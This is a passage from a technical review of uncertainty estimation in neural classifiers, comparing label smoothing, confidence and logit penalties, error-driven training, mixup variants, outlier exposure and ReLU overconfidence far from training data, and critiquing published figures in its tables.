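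On ImageNet and Cityscapes, normalisation brought the smoothed networks close to those trained with cross-entropy, and the smoothed networks kept their better accuracy at full coverage. It made little difference to the cross-entropy networks, whose top logits carry hardly any extra information about errors once confidence is known. This helps to explain why Cattelan and Silva found that normalisation improved many but not all pretrained models.

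A smoothed network's logits therefore still contain information about errors that its predictive entropy does not fully reflect. The normalised score that recovers this information is neither a probability nor an entropy, so it does not provide an interpretable "I don't know". Choosing p also requires held-out data.

Training with a negative α could also reverse the effect, but Xia and colleagues found that it can make training unstable. A negative α rewards the network without limit for pushing the probabilities of wrong classes towards zero.

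### Calibration against refinement

Smoothing became popular partly because it often improves calibration, so it may seem odd that it makes errors harder to find. Singh and colleagues separate calibration from refinement, by which they mean how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. They measure refinement with AUROC. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the expected calibration error has a simple form:

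ECE = average confidence − accuracy

Lowering an overconfident network's average confidence can therefore reduce its ECE on its own, regardless of how the ranking changes. Singh and colleagues then derive a formula in which a higher AUROC directly reduces ECE, but this step looks wrong because it replaces the classifier's accuracy with the average accuracy of a detector that sorts the classifier's predictions into right and wrong. For their DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the formula gives 0.54, while the network's accuracy is 0.96.

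Their experiments, which don't depend on that formula, compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, the confidence penalty, focal loss and other methods. All values are percentages, and AUROC measures error detection.

| Training | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10: ECE, AUROC | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100: ECE, AUROC | ResNet-50, ImageNet: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.69, 93.80 | 8.47, 87.07 | 3.37, 86.78 |
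| Label smoothing | 3.82, 73.46 | 8.22, 81.36 | 5.86, 85.14 |
| Confidence penalty | 2.37, 93.64 | 6.10, 86.78 | 2.02, 86.41 |
| Focal loss | 1.73, 92.40 | 3.06, 86.59 | 8.21, 85.17 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered AUROC by 20 points and also worsened calibration. With VGG-16 on the same dataset, it improved ECE from 4.80% to 3.86% but lowered AUROC from 90.9% to 76.0%. Choosing between the two VGG-16 networks by ECE alone would select the one whose errors are much harder to detect.

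The fall in AUROC on ImageNet, from 86.78% to 85.14%, looks small next to Xia and colleagues' results. But AUROC counts all pairs of right and wrong predictions equally, while meeting an error limit of 1% depends almost entirely on the most confident predictions. A few hundred confident errors can therefore make that limit unreachable while hardly changing the AUROC.

Smoothing also made errors harder to detect on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original CIFAR-10 images. It improved the VGG-16's calibration, reducing ECE from 11.28% to 6.84%, but lowered its AUROC for detecting errors from 86.2% to 77.4%.

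### When the penalty is too strong

Yun, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Class-wise Predictions via Self-knowledge Distillation*, provide a striking case of overshooting. They proposed a different regulariser and used a maximum-entropy penalty, the same type as the confidence penalty, as one of their baselines. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, they report:

| Training | Error rate (%) | ECE (%) |
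|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 24.71 | 15.45 |
| Label smoothing | 22.69 | 13.20 |
| Maximum-entropy penalty | 22.72 | 56.41 |

The penalty made the network more accurate but nearly quadrupled its expected calibration error (ECE). In any bin, confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the bin's error rate, so overconfidence can add at most 22.72 points to the ECE, and at least 33 points must come from underconfidence.

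If the network was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 77.28 − 56.41, or about 21%, although it was right 77% of the time. A hundred-class prediction with that confidence can have an entropy of 4.1 nats, about 90% of the maximum. The network's errors would then have high entropy, as desired, but so would its correct predictions. It would also do well on NBAUCC, because low confidence by itself improves that score.

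The same thing happened on all four other image datasets for which Yun and colleagues report calibration. The penalty's ECE was 42% to 52%, compared with 14% to 18% for cross-entropy. Yun and colleagues chose their own method's settings by validation error, and if they chose the penalty's settings the same way, that would explain how it could improve accuracy while making calibration much worse. These results don't show that the penalty damaged the ranking. Temperature scaling with T below 1 could restore much of the lost confidence, and the errors might then be as easy to find as before.

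Clarté and colleagues found the same progression in logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights. The classifier was overconfident when the penalty was weak and underconfident when it was strong. Choosing the penalty strength by validation loss usually gave better calibration than choosing it by validation error. But among inputs that received a confidence of 0.75, the best achievable estimates of the true probability were more spread out when the strength was chosen by loss, so the confidence was a less reliable guide to any single input.

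### Do other penalties cause the same harm?

A confidence penalty appears to do much less harm than label smoothing. In Singh and colleagues' table, it reduced the AUROC by less than half a point in all three cases. Elsewhere in the table, it raised the AUROC of a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 92.8% but lowered that of a VGG-16 by 2.6 points. Singh and colleagues suspect that their penalty was weak, because it improved calibration less than the other methods did. The comparison therefore shows that a mild penalty can be nearly harmless, but it doesn't show what happens when a stronger one brings entropy close to the maximum.

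*Selective Learning* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared both penalties on more datasets. It measured the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the area above that of a perfect ordering of the same predictions. Lower is better, and the ± values give the spread between runs.

| Test | Cross-entropy | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 (photographs of food) | 1.62 ± 0.01 | 1.63 ± 0.02 | 2.21 ± 0.03 |
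| ImageNetBG (ImageNet pictures) | 1.23 ± 0.01 | 1.33 ± 0.07 | 1.34 ± 0.03 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue scans from a new hospital) | 3.41 ± 0.66 | 3.42 ± 0.36 | 4.41 ± 0.71 |
| CIFAR-8-2 | 1.84 ± 0.66 | 2.67 ± 1.08 | 5.01 ± 2.95 |
| CIFAR-80-20 | 4.60 ± 0.18 | 4.44 ± 0.05 | 3.90 ± 0.14 |

On Food101, smoothing clearly made the ranking worse. The confidence penalty left the ranking unchanged but raised the ECE from 4.8% to 8.1%, another case in which calibration changed and ranking did not. Results on the tissue scans and CIFAR-8-2 vary too much between runs for firm conclusions.

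Smoothing did improve the ranking on one dataset, CIFAR-80-20. Han and colleagues built it by keeping 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and randomly assigning those classes' labels to images from the other 20, so about a fifth of the training labels were meaningless. A network trained with plain cross-entropy learns such labels with high confidence, so weakening their influence may do more good than harm. However, smoothing did worse on average than cross-entropy on CIFAR-8-2, which has the same design with fewer classes, so label noise alone does not guarantee a benefit.

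Han and colleagues argue that all these penalties are flawed because they act on every training input regardless of difficulty. A strong penalty then makes the network underconfident on easy inputs, while a weak one leaves it overconfident on hard ones. This is a sensible objection to the confidence levels these penalties produce, but underconfidence on easy inputs damages the ranking only if the network becomes less confident on them than on harder inputs.

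There is no direct evidence on how penalties on the size of the logits, which Joo and Chung recommend, affect ranking. Xia and colleagues and Singh and colleagues did not test them, and the NBAUCC scores in Joo and Chung's comparison depend on both ranking and the level of confidence. Beck and colleagues found that logit penalties in linear classifiers hardly change the direction of the weight vector. With two classes, that direction alone determines how inputs rank by confidence, so a penalty should have little effect on error detection. This theory gives only weak guidance for deep networks, because they also learn their features, and a penalty could change those for better or worse.

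An L2 penalty on logits might counteract the high top logits that accompany errors in label-smoothed networks. Label smoothing acts only on differences between logits, so it has much the same effect on logits of 10 and 8 as on logits of 8 and 6. An L2 penalty shrinks the larger pair more, although nobody has shown that adding one improves the ranking.

The higher accuracy of Joo and Chung's penalised networks does not show that their errors are easier to pick out either, because label smoothing also improved accuracy on ImageNet but made confident errors more common. An AUROC or a risk-coverage curve for networks trained with L1 and PER would show whether these penalties have the same side effect.

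## Can the penalty be aimed at errors and unfamiliar inputs alone?

The penalty can be aimed at errors and unfamiliar inputs to a degree. Applying it to selected inputs can raise entropy on those inputs without raising it on all of them, and in several tests this gave better detection than MC-dropout or an ensemble. Choosing the inputs is difficult because the errors and unfamiliar inputs that matter arrive after training. Every method therefore has to train on substitutes, and the gain depends on how good they are.

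### Raising entropy on training errors

The most literal approach is to find the training examples that the network gets wrong and raise its entropy on those. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2024), in *Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training*, start from a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, cut the learning rate a thousandfold and repeat these steps:

1. Run the network on the whole training set and separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong.
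2. Draw a random subset of the right ones, equal in size to the wrong ones.
3. Train on batches that are half right and half wrong, with a different loss for each half.

The losses are

wrong examples: cross-entropy − H

right examples: cross-entropy + H

where H is the predictive entropy from MC-dropout. The first line is the plain confidence penalty with a weight of 1. The second line rewards confidence.

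On an error, the cross-entropy and entropy terms both lower the wrong top logit and raise the correct one. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 0, as in the earlier example, but the second class is correct. Cross-entropy gives gradients of 0.867, −0.883 and 0.016, and subtracting the entropy adds 0.258, −0.200 and −0.059. If the first class is correct, the entropy term changes sign and the gradient on the top logit goes from −0.133 to −0.391, so training raises that logit almost three times as strongly as cross-entropy alone would.

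Mendes and colleagues used MC-dropout to compute uncertainty for nearly all the methods they compared, so their network trained with plain cross-entropy is the MC-dropout baseline. The ensemble had five members. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, followed by the error rate, both in percent.

| Network and data | MC-dropout | Deep ensemble | Error-driven training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.2, 51.3 | 80.9, 50.6 | 87.8, 43.9 |
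| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.4, 29.6 | 69.6, 33.2 | 89.1, 27.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.6, 10.3 | 84.0, 8.7 | 92.1, 9.9 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 84.1, 4.7 | 75.6, 4.3 | 92.7, 4.7 |

Error-driven training ranked errors best on all four datasets, beating MC-dropout by 5 to 12 points. These large gains concern ranking rather than the level of confidence.

The baselines look weak, though. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 mislabels about a quarter of ImageNet images, not half, and on CIFAR-100 the ensemble made more mistakes than a single network, although averaging normally reduces them. The ensemble members may have had too little training, but that would not explain everything, since on CIFAR-10 and SVHN the ensemble had the lowest error rate of the three and was still the worst at ranking its errors. As in Joo and Chung's comparison, part of the reason may be that averaging corrects some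 of the easiest errors.

Error-driven training had a smaller advantage over the ensemble on altered images. On CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, it had an AUROC of 79.6%, against 73.4% for the ensemble and 67.6% for MC-dropout. The noisy pictures still have correct labels, so this test measures error detection under corruption, although Mendes and colleagues call it an out-of-distribution test. In another experiment, they trained every network on adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to raise the loss. On adversarial test images from CIFAR-100, the ensemble nearly matched error-driven training, with 85.2% against 85.3%.

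One simple experiment shows how error-driven training can distort a network's probabilities while improving its ranking of predictions by uncertainty. A network decides whether a picture contains a cat, and the system reverses the answer whenever uncertainty is above a threshold. Reversals can't reduce a calibrated network's error rate, because with two classes its predicted class is right at least half the time at every level of confidence. Yet they cut the error-driven network's error rate from 15.2% to 13.9%, while raising the MC-dropout baseline's from 15.2% to 22.1%. More than half of the error-driven network's reversed answers must therefore have been wrong, although it had given each a probability of at least 0.5. Those probabilities were too confident, even though the entropy computed from them was good at finding errors.

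It also isn't clear that higher entropy on errors produces the gain, because half of the loss lowers entropy on correct predictions. *Improving Uncertainty-Error Correspondence in Deep Bayesian Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) applied a different loss with the same aim to CT and MR scans. Uncertainty fell at correctly labelled points and stayed about the same at wrongly labelled ones. That is enough to improve error detection, even though the errors are no closer to maximum entropy.

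### What if the network has almost no training errors?

This method has few errors to train on when a network fits its training set well. Singh and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, for example, misclassified only about five of its 50,000 training images, so each round of error-driven training would use ten images. Their less accurate ImageNet network would supply about 280,000 errors.

The number of misclassified examples also falls during training. Cross-entropy still applies to them, and once the network gives the correct class the highest probability on one of them, the next split moves that example to the correctly classified group, where the loss lowers its entropy again. Only examples that the network repeatedly fails to learn stay at high entropy.

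Mendes and colleagues found their largest gains with larger models and datasets, where the networks were less accurate, and they attribute this to having more errors to train on. Their results fit this explanation only loosely, since the improvement over MC-dropout was greater on SVHN, where the network was wrong 4.7% of the time, than on ImageNet. Even so, a network that fits its training set is unlikely to show these gains unless training stops earlier or the errors come from elsewhere. Held-out images are an obvious source because errors on them resemble errors on new data, but images set aside for this purpose can't be used for ordinary training.

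Han and colleagues avoid the problem with a quota. Their method, dynamic regularisation, sorts each training batch by loss and treats a fixed share η of it as beyond the network's ability, whether or not the network classifies those examples correctly:

highest-loss share η: β × KL divergence between the prediction and the uniform distribution

all other examples: cross-entropy

With η = 0.2, the 20 hardest images in a batch of 100 get no cross-entropy term, so cross-entropy no longer works against the penalty on those images. Because the quota is fixed, every batch supplies examples for the penalty throughout training. However, the quota may also select images that are difficult but learnable, such as those from rare classes.

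The method's mean excess area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was below cross-entropy's on all five datasets, though on the tissue scans the gap was within the spread between runs. On Food101 it was 1.46, compared with 1.62 for cross-entropy and 1.63 for the confidence penalty on all inputs. On ImageNetBG the corresponding figures were 0.89, 1.23 and 1.33. Accuracy also rose slightly on all five datasets. Selection therefore appears to improve the ranking where penalising all inputs did not, but these comparisons do not include MC-dropout or ensembles.

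Two successors appeared in 2025. *CLUE* also trains uncertainty to align with error, and presents this as a way to calibrate the network. It lists error-driven training among the methods that have outperformed post-training adjustments, which change only the output layer and depend on held-out data. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation with Confidence-Aware Training Data* instead trains the network on experts' estimates of how likely they are to be wrong when they label blood-typing images. These targets remain available when the network fits its training set, but they require experts to judge the images.

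### Moving training texts away from the data

Errors in the training set say nothing about inputs from unknown classes. Kong and colleagues generate substitutes for these from the training data. They work with embeddings, the vectors that represent a text inside BERT, and assume that real texts occupy a thin region of that space, the data manifold. For every training text x with label y they create two artificial ones:

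- The on-manifold input x′ lies very close to x, shifted so that its features become more like those of a second training text. Its target is 90% the label of x and 10% the label of the second text.
- The off-manifold input x″ lies ten times further from x, in the direction that most increases the loss. Earlier research suggests that this direction leads away from real data. It has no label, and training maximises its entropy.

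The full loss, with all weights equal to 1 as in their experiments, is

cross-entropy on x + KL(target‖p(x′)) − H(p(x″))

Unlike label smoothing, the on-manifold target puts probability on at most two classes. If the off-manifold input is too close to the data, the penalty falls on inputs that resemble real texts and makes the network underconfident. If it is too far away, OOD detection gets worse.

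The next table gives NBAUCC with a bound of 0.5, for errors first and then for OOD texts.

| Training data (OOD texts) | MC-dropout | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | On- and off-manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 newsgroups (film reviews) | 5.28, 25.10 | 6.75, 41.08 | 10.35, 47.00 | 10.76, 63.92 |
| 15 newsgroups (the other 5) | 4.37, 3.99 | 4.72, 5.70 | 8.54, 8.78 | 9.10, 9.69 |
| Web of Science, 134 classes (news) | 24.16, 53.52 | 23.56, 58.48 | 25.13, 56.67 | 30.80, 71.13 |
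| Web of Science, 100 classes (the other 34) | 20.44, 27.28 | 20.37, 27.12 | 20.49, 27.73 | 26.93, 35.60 |
| Yahoo questions, 10 topics (Yelp reviews) | 10.75, 15.93 | 16.15, 19.81 | 15.47, 23.47 | 17.88, 29.40 |
| Yahoo questions, 8 topics (the other 2) | 10.12, 9.98 | 11.19, 12.02 | 12.89, 13.78 | 14.34, 14.94 |

The targeted penalty scores highest in every test, but its advantage over the plain confidence penalty depends on the data. For detecting errors on 20 Newsgroups, the plain penalty scores almost as high. On Web of Science, the plain penalty barely improves on MC-dropout, while the targeted penalty improves on it by more than 6 points.

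Lower confidence on errors and unfamiliar inputs raises NBAUCC even if they are ranked no better against correct predictions, so part of this lead may come from lower confidence alone. Raising the bound to 1 reduces that effect, and the targeted method still comes first in all 12 tests. On film reviews it then scores 66.36, against 54.20 for the confidence penalty and 44.96 for MC-dropout. For errors on the full Web of Science data, its lead over MC-dropout shrinks to 2.5 points (43.70 against 41.20). Kong and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unclear how much the ranking improved. They also chose the competing methods' settings for the lowest ECE, which may not give the best detection.

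Removing one regulariser at a time shows that each works better on a different kind of unfamiliar text. The score for film reviews was 55.40 with only the off-manifold term and at most 43.87 with only the on-manifold term. For the five unseen newsgroups the order reversed, with 6.22 for the off-manifold term and up to 7.94 for the on-manifold term. Maximising entropy away from the data thus helps most with texts that are clearly unlike the training data. The smoother transition between known classes matters more for new topics from the same source, which lie closer to that data. Used alone, the off-manifold term also lowered accuracy by between half a point and one point.

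*Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data* (2021) generates inputs in regions where the network is unjustifiably confident and pushes its predictions there towards the label prior, the overall frequency of each class. If 90% of training examples belong to one class, the entropy of this target is well below the maximum.

### Mixtures of two classes

For images, an easy way to produce an unfamiliar input is to blend two familiar ones. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Mix-MaxEnt*, take a weighted average of two pictures from different classes and maximise the entropy of the prediction on the result:

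loss = cross-entropy on the training images − λ × H on the mixtures

The aim is an "entropy barrier" between the classes, so that an input that falls between them gets an uncertain prediction. The reported results show better accuracy, calibration and uncertainty estimates on OOD inputs.

Maximum entropy is a strange target for such a mixture. Like the blurred cat-or-dog photograph, an even blend of two classes calls for an entropy of 0.69 nats. The same researchers adopted that target a year later. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, train on

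loss = cross-entropy on x with its label + η × cross-entropy on the mixture with its mixed label

The first term keeps predictions on clean images confident, while the second, with η = 1 and a mixing proportion close to one half, pushes the entropy on the mixtures towards about 0.6 to 0.69 nats.

The older method Mixup uses only the second term, mostly with proportions near 0 or 1. The network therefore never trains on a clean image with a definite label, and its entropy is high nearly everywhere. Pinto and colleagues compared the methods using a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the AUROC for detecting images from each OOD dataset.

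| Training | Accuracy (%) | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.14 | 96.00 | 88.61 | 86.44 |
| Mixup | 97.01 | 87.53 | 83.17 | 84.02 |
| RegMixup | 97.46 | 96.72 | 89.63 | 90.19 |

Mixup raised entropy on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and detection of SVHN digits fell by more than 8 points. RegMixup raised entropy selectively, to a target less than a third of the maximum, and detection improved on all three datasets by a modest 0.7 to 3.8 points over cross-entropy. Pinto and colleagues state that RegMixup outperforms deep ensembles in most cases.

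Mixup also shows how much the choice of score matters. In Kong and colleagues' text experiments, it improved NBAUCC over plain BERT in all 12 tests. Text and images may respond differently to mixup, but higher entropy on all inputs would also produce this combination of a better NBAUCC and a worse AUROC.

Blending is hard to apply when a network labels every pixel of a scene. In *A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation*, Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2023) blurred parts of the image instead. In 500 street scenes, they left objects from 12 classes sharp, blurred everything else beyond recognition and maximised entropy on the blurred pixels. The network then more often gave high-entropy predictions on real unknown objects and low-entropy predictions on known classes.

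Generated inputs can also be used to improve accuracy. In *Maximizing Entropy on Adversarial Examples Can Improve Generalization*, Setlur et al. maximise entropy on altered examples with unclear labels and report 1 to 3% higher test accuracy when they add this to existing regularisation.

### Outlier exposure

Real data from elsewhere can replace the artificial inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second dataset of images or texts that belong to none of the classes. For a classifier, the loss on a training input x and an outlier x′ is

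−ln p_y(x) − (λ/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x′)

The second term is smallest when the prediction on the outlier is uniform. Apart from a constant, it equals KL(u‖p), the divergence that label smoothing applies to every training input, but here it applies only to inputs for which a uniform output is appropriate. Hendrycks and colleagues report that training with this term significantly improves anomaly detection in vision and language tasks, even for kinds of anomalies absent from the outlier set.

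How well outlier exposure carries over to other datasets depends on the outliers used in training. *Raising the Bar* (2023) applied it to a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, using several outlier sets, and measured the AUROC for each of the other datasets. The "Near CIFAR-100" set is designed to resemble the training data.

| Outliers in training (number of classes) | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Near CIFAR-100 |
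|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 80.54 | 81.84 | 62.69 |
| SVHN (10) | – | 82.97 | 82.77 | 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 84.45 | – | 82.98 | 64.52 |
| Near CIFAR-100 (100) | 87.23 | 84.31 | 85.63 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | 87.09 | 84.52 | – | 65.73 |
| ImageNet subset (500) | 89.01 | 85.60 | 83.57 | 66.24 |

Every outlier set improved detection of every other dataset, so the network learned to do more than recognise the outliers it trained on. Training on house-number digits even improved detection of CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles by 2.4 points. More varied outliers generally helped more. But the inputs most like the training data remained hard to detect whichever outliers the network trained on. Their AUROC started at 62.7% and rose by at most 3.6 points.

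*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) describes similar limits in anomaly detection, where outlier exposure falls short when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies very subtle. On MVTec-AD, a set of manufacturing photographs, random natural images were not very informative as outliers. A scratched metal part looks far more like an intact one than like a photograph of a beach, so a network can give the beach photograph a uniform output without learning anything about scratches.

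### Is the comparison with averaging fair?

Error-driven training, mixtures, and the displaced texts of Kong and colleagues use only the training data, so they can be compared fairly with MC-dropout and ensembles. Outlier exposure uses additional data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) ranks negative examples by how informative they are, from artificial ones through auxiliary data to true anomalies, and notes that even a few labelled anomalies improve detection significantly. A high score for outlier exposure therefore reflects the additional data as well as the loss.

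Comparing a single network trained with a penalty on outliers to an ordinary ensemble cannot separate the benefit of the penalty from the benefit of the extra images. This matters little to someone who has suitable outliers and wants the best detector, but it does matter when asking whether a penalty works better than averaging. The two can be combined, since each member of an ensemble can train on the same outliers with the same loss, and so can a network with dropout.

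The choice of outliers can also make the method look better than it is. Gummadi and colleagues object that this choice biases a network towards whatever its engineers expect to encounter, and Han and colleagues add that a hand-picked set may not represent the inputs that arrive in use. Benchmarks can hide this when the same researchers choose both the outliers and the test sets. The *Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that someone has to scrape, curate or download the outliers. This is easy for a photograph classifier, but there may be no large collection of plausible outliers for a rare type of medical image.

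## Can any of the three be relied on far from the training data?

None of the three methods makes a network extrapolate reliably far from the training data. A penalty acts only on the inputs used in training, whether ordinary images or chosen outliers. If we scale an input up far enough, an ordinary network nearly always becomes almost certain of some class, and a logit penalty does not prevent this. Under the same scaling, the uncertainty from MC-dropout and deep ensembles settles at a fixed level, which may be high or low. Photographs have bounded pixel values, so they never get that far away. A bigger problem for them is that a network can give an unfamiliar image the same internal features as a familiar one.

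### Why confidence grows with distance

Most image networks discussed so far use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a given input, some hidden units are active and the rest output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, each layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so the whole network does too:

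logits = Vx + a

Each pattern of active units corresponds to one flat-sided region of input space with its own V and a. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so it has finitely many regions, and some must extend to infinity.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, follow an input x as it is multiplied by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. With finitely many regions, the scaled input must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

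α(vₖ·x) + aₖ

where vₖ is row k of V. The class with the steepest slope vₖ·x pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its confidence tends to 1. The proof requires that no region's V has two identical rows, and the result holds for almost every direction. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. Their result also covers convolutions, residual connections, pooling and leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them.

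A network with one input, two hidden units and two classes is enough to show the effect. Let its logits be

z₁ = max(0, x − 1), z₂ = max(0, 2 − x)

and suppose that all training inputs lie between 0 and 3. There are three regions: below 1, between 1 and 2, and above 2. At x = 1.5 both logits are 0.5 and the network is completely undecided. Above 2, z₂ stays at zero while z₁ keeps growing.

| α | Input | Lead of class 1 | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
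|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 12 | 11 | 0.99998 | 0.0002 |

Temperature scaling only postpones this. With T = 5, the network reaches a confidence of 0.99998 at an input of 56 instead of 12.

The softmax does not by itself cause high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that the softmax output of a radial basis function network approaches the uniform distribution far from all the training points. The network's logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink with the distance to each training point, so every logit approaches zero there.

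They also tested the scaling on trained networks, using images of random noise. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled images are invalid because they have pixel values above the maximum of 1. But after they clipped these values to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping would leave about seven in eight pixel values at the maximum, so the images would be nearly white and few cameras would produce them.

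### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues then tried to lower confidence far from the data by also training on noise images. For each noise image, their method searches for the nearby altered image with the highest confidence and trains the network to lower its confidence on that image. The table compares a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary one. AUROC measures how well each network distinguishes each set from CIFAR-10 test images.

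| Test images | Ordinary: mean confidence, AUROC (%) | Noise-trained: mean confidence, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.83, 82.7 | 0.10, 100 |
| SVHN | 0.80, 85.0 | 0.26, 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76, 85.6 | 0.76, 85.2 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.74, 87.2 | 0.75, 85.8 |

The benefit carried over from noise to house numbers (SVHN) but not to photographs of unfamiliar objects and rooms, although a network trained on SVHN did get better at detecting all the photograph sets. This difference is another reason to be cautious about results that use SVHN as the only OOD dataset, as Joo and Chung's do.

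The network also remained a ReLU network, so scaling an input up far enough still produced high confidence. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem completely.

### Does averaging help?

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to MC-dropout and ensembles. It scales only one feature, which suits medical records better than images. For example, a hospital that switches from recording weight in kilograms to grams multiplies that feature by a thousand.

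Their theorem has three premises:

- Every member, whether a separate network or a dropout mask, is a ReLU network with a softmax output.
- In the region where the scaled input ends up, each member's V has no zero entries, so every logit responds to every feature.
- The uncertainty score is the maximum softmax probability, the predictive entropy, the mutual information or the class variance (how much the members' probabilities for a class vary, averaged over classes).

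Under these conditions, the score converges to a fixed value as the feature grows. The proof goes as follows:

1. Each member has its own regions, and the scaled input eventually stays inside one region of each.
2. There, every logit has a non-zero slope, so it heads for plus or minus infinity.
3. The softmax saturates, and each member's probabilities stop changing.
4. All four scores depend only on those probabilities, so they stop changing too.

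Ulmer and Cinà express this through gradients. They state that the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the whole input tends to zero, which is slightly too strong. If two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between their logits stays constant as the feature grows, and changing the other features can still change that gap. Even so, the score settles as the scaled feature grows, even if some slopes are zero, because only the classes with the steepest slope keep any probability, and their shares approach fixed values. The conclusion that the score settles therefore holds under weaker assumptions than the theorem's.

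If no two classes tie, every member becomes certain of one class. Member entropy then disappears, and the entropy of the average depends only on how the members' votes split. For an ensemble of five, some of the possible values are:

| Votes | Limiting entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All five for one class | 0 |
| Four against one | 0.50 |
| Three against two | 0.67 |
| Five different classes | 1.61 |

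Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models cannot reliably detect OOD inputs, but the theorem alone shows only that uncertainty stops rising with distance from the training data. It could level off well above its value on familiar inputs, and a threshold would then separate the two. However, nothing in training determines that level. An ensemble whose members all extrapolate in the same way will be certain, however far away the input is.

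Ulmer and Cinà's experiments use two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. A single network, MC-dropout and an ordinary ensemble all produced large open regions of constant certainty around the data, while uncertainty stayed high along the decision boundary. With mutual information as the score, MC-dropout was correctly most certain around the training points, but a band of certainty also stretched into places with no data. The band was weaker for the ordinary ensemble and almost disappeared for an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ. More varied members therefore help, at least in two dimensions, although the anchored ensemble's predictive entropy still had regions of constant certainty.

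The theorem does not apply to discrete features, because they cannot be scaled. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models. Even if it does, neither proof covers transformers, because their attention and normalisation layers are not affine on fixed regions.

### Does a logit penalty escape?

Joo and Chung write that structural flaws like the one Hein and colleagues describe can be "easily cured" by adding a penalty. This is wrong for scaled inputs. A penalty changes the values in V and a, but the network is still affine on each of finitely many regions. The theorem would fail to apply only if at least two classes had identical rows in V far from the data, and the penalty does not encourage this.

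Joo and Chung measured logit norms only on inputs from the training distribution, where PER reduced the norm on CIFAR-100 to about a sixth. If PER reduced the slopes in the outer regions by the same factor, an input would have to lie roughly six times further out to reach the same confidence. Ordinary weight decay also had a limited effect. Hein and colleagues trained all their networks with a weight decay rate of 0.0005, five times the rate for Joo and Chung's ResNet, and scaling up the inputs still brought the networks' confidence close to 100%.

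Joo and Chung mention a second flaw that a penalty does address. Entropy is highest only when all K logits are equal, which happens in a negligible part of the space of possible logits. Shorter logit vectors lie closer to that part, so a penalty makes high entropy more common wherever it keeps logits short.

We can learn little about natural images from these limits. An image of a house number has pixel values between 0 and 1, just like a photograph of a cat, so arguments about α tending to infinity do not apply to it. The entropy of the penalised networks' predictions on SVHN digits is evidence about how they behave on those digits, but a general tendency to become less certain with distance cannot explain it, because ReLU networks have no such tendency.

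### When unfamiliar inputs get familiar features

The last layer of a classifier receives only a vector of features computed by the earlier layers. Training favours features that separate the known classes and allows the network to discard everything else. A network that recognises trucks by their wheels and straight edges might therefore give a photograph of a pram nearly the same features as a truck. This is called feature collapse: the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same part of feature space as familiar ones.

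If two images have identical features, they have identical logits, so no score computed from those logits can separate them, whatever the temperature. MC-dropout also can't separate them if the only dropout comes after the feature layer, because both images then have the same distribution of outputs. A deep ensemble has a better chance of separating them, since separately trained networks may discard different information.

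Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, try to prevent collapse by limiting how much the network can distort distances:

K_L × input distance ≤ feature distance ≤ K_U × input distance

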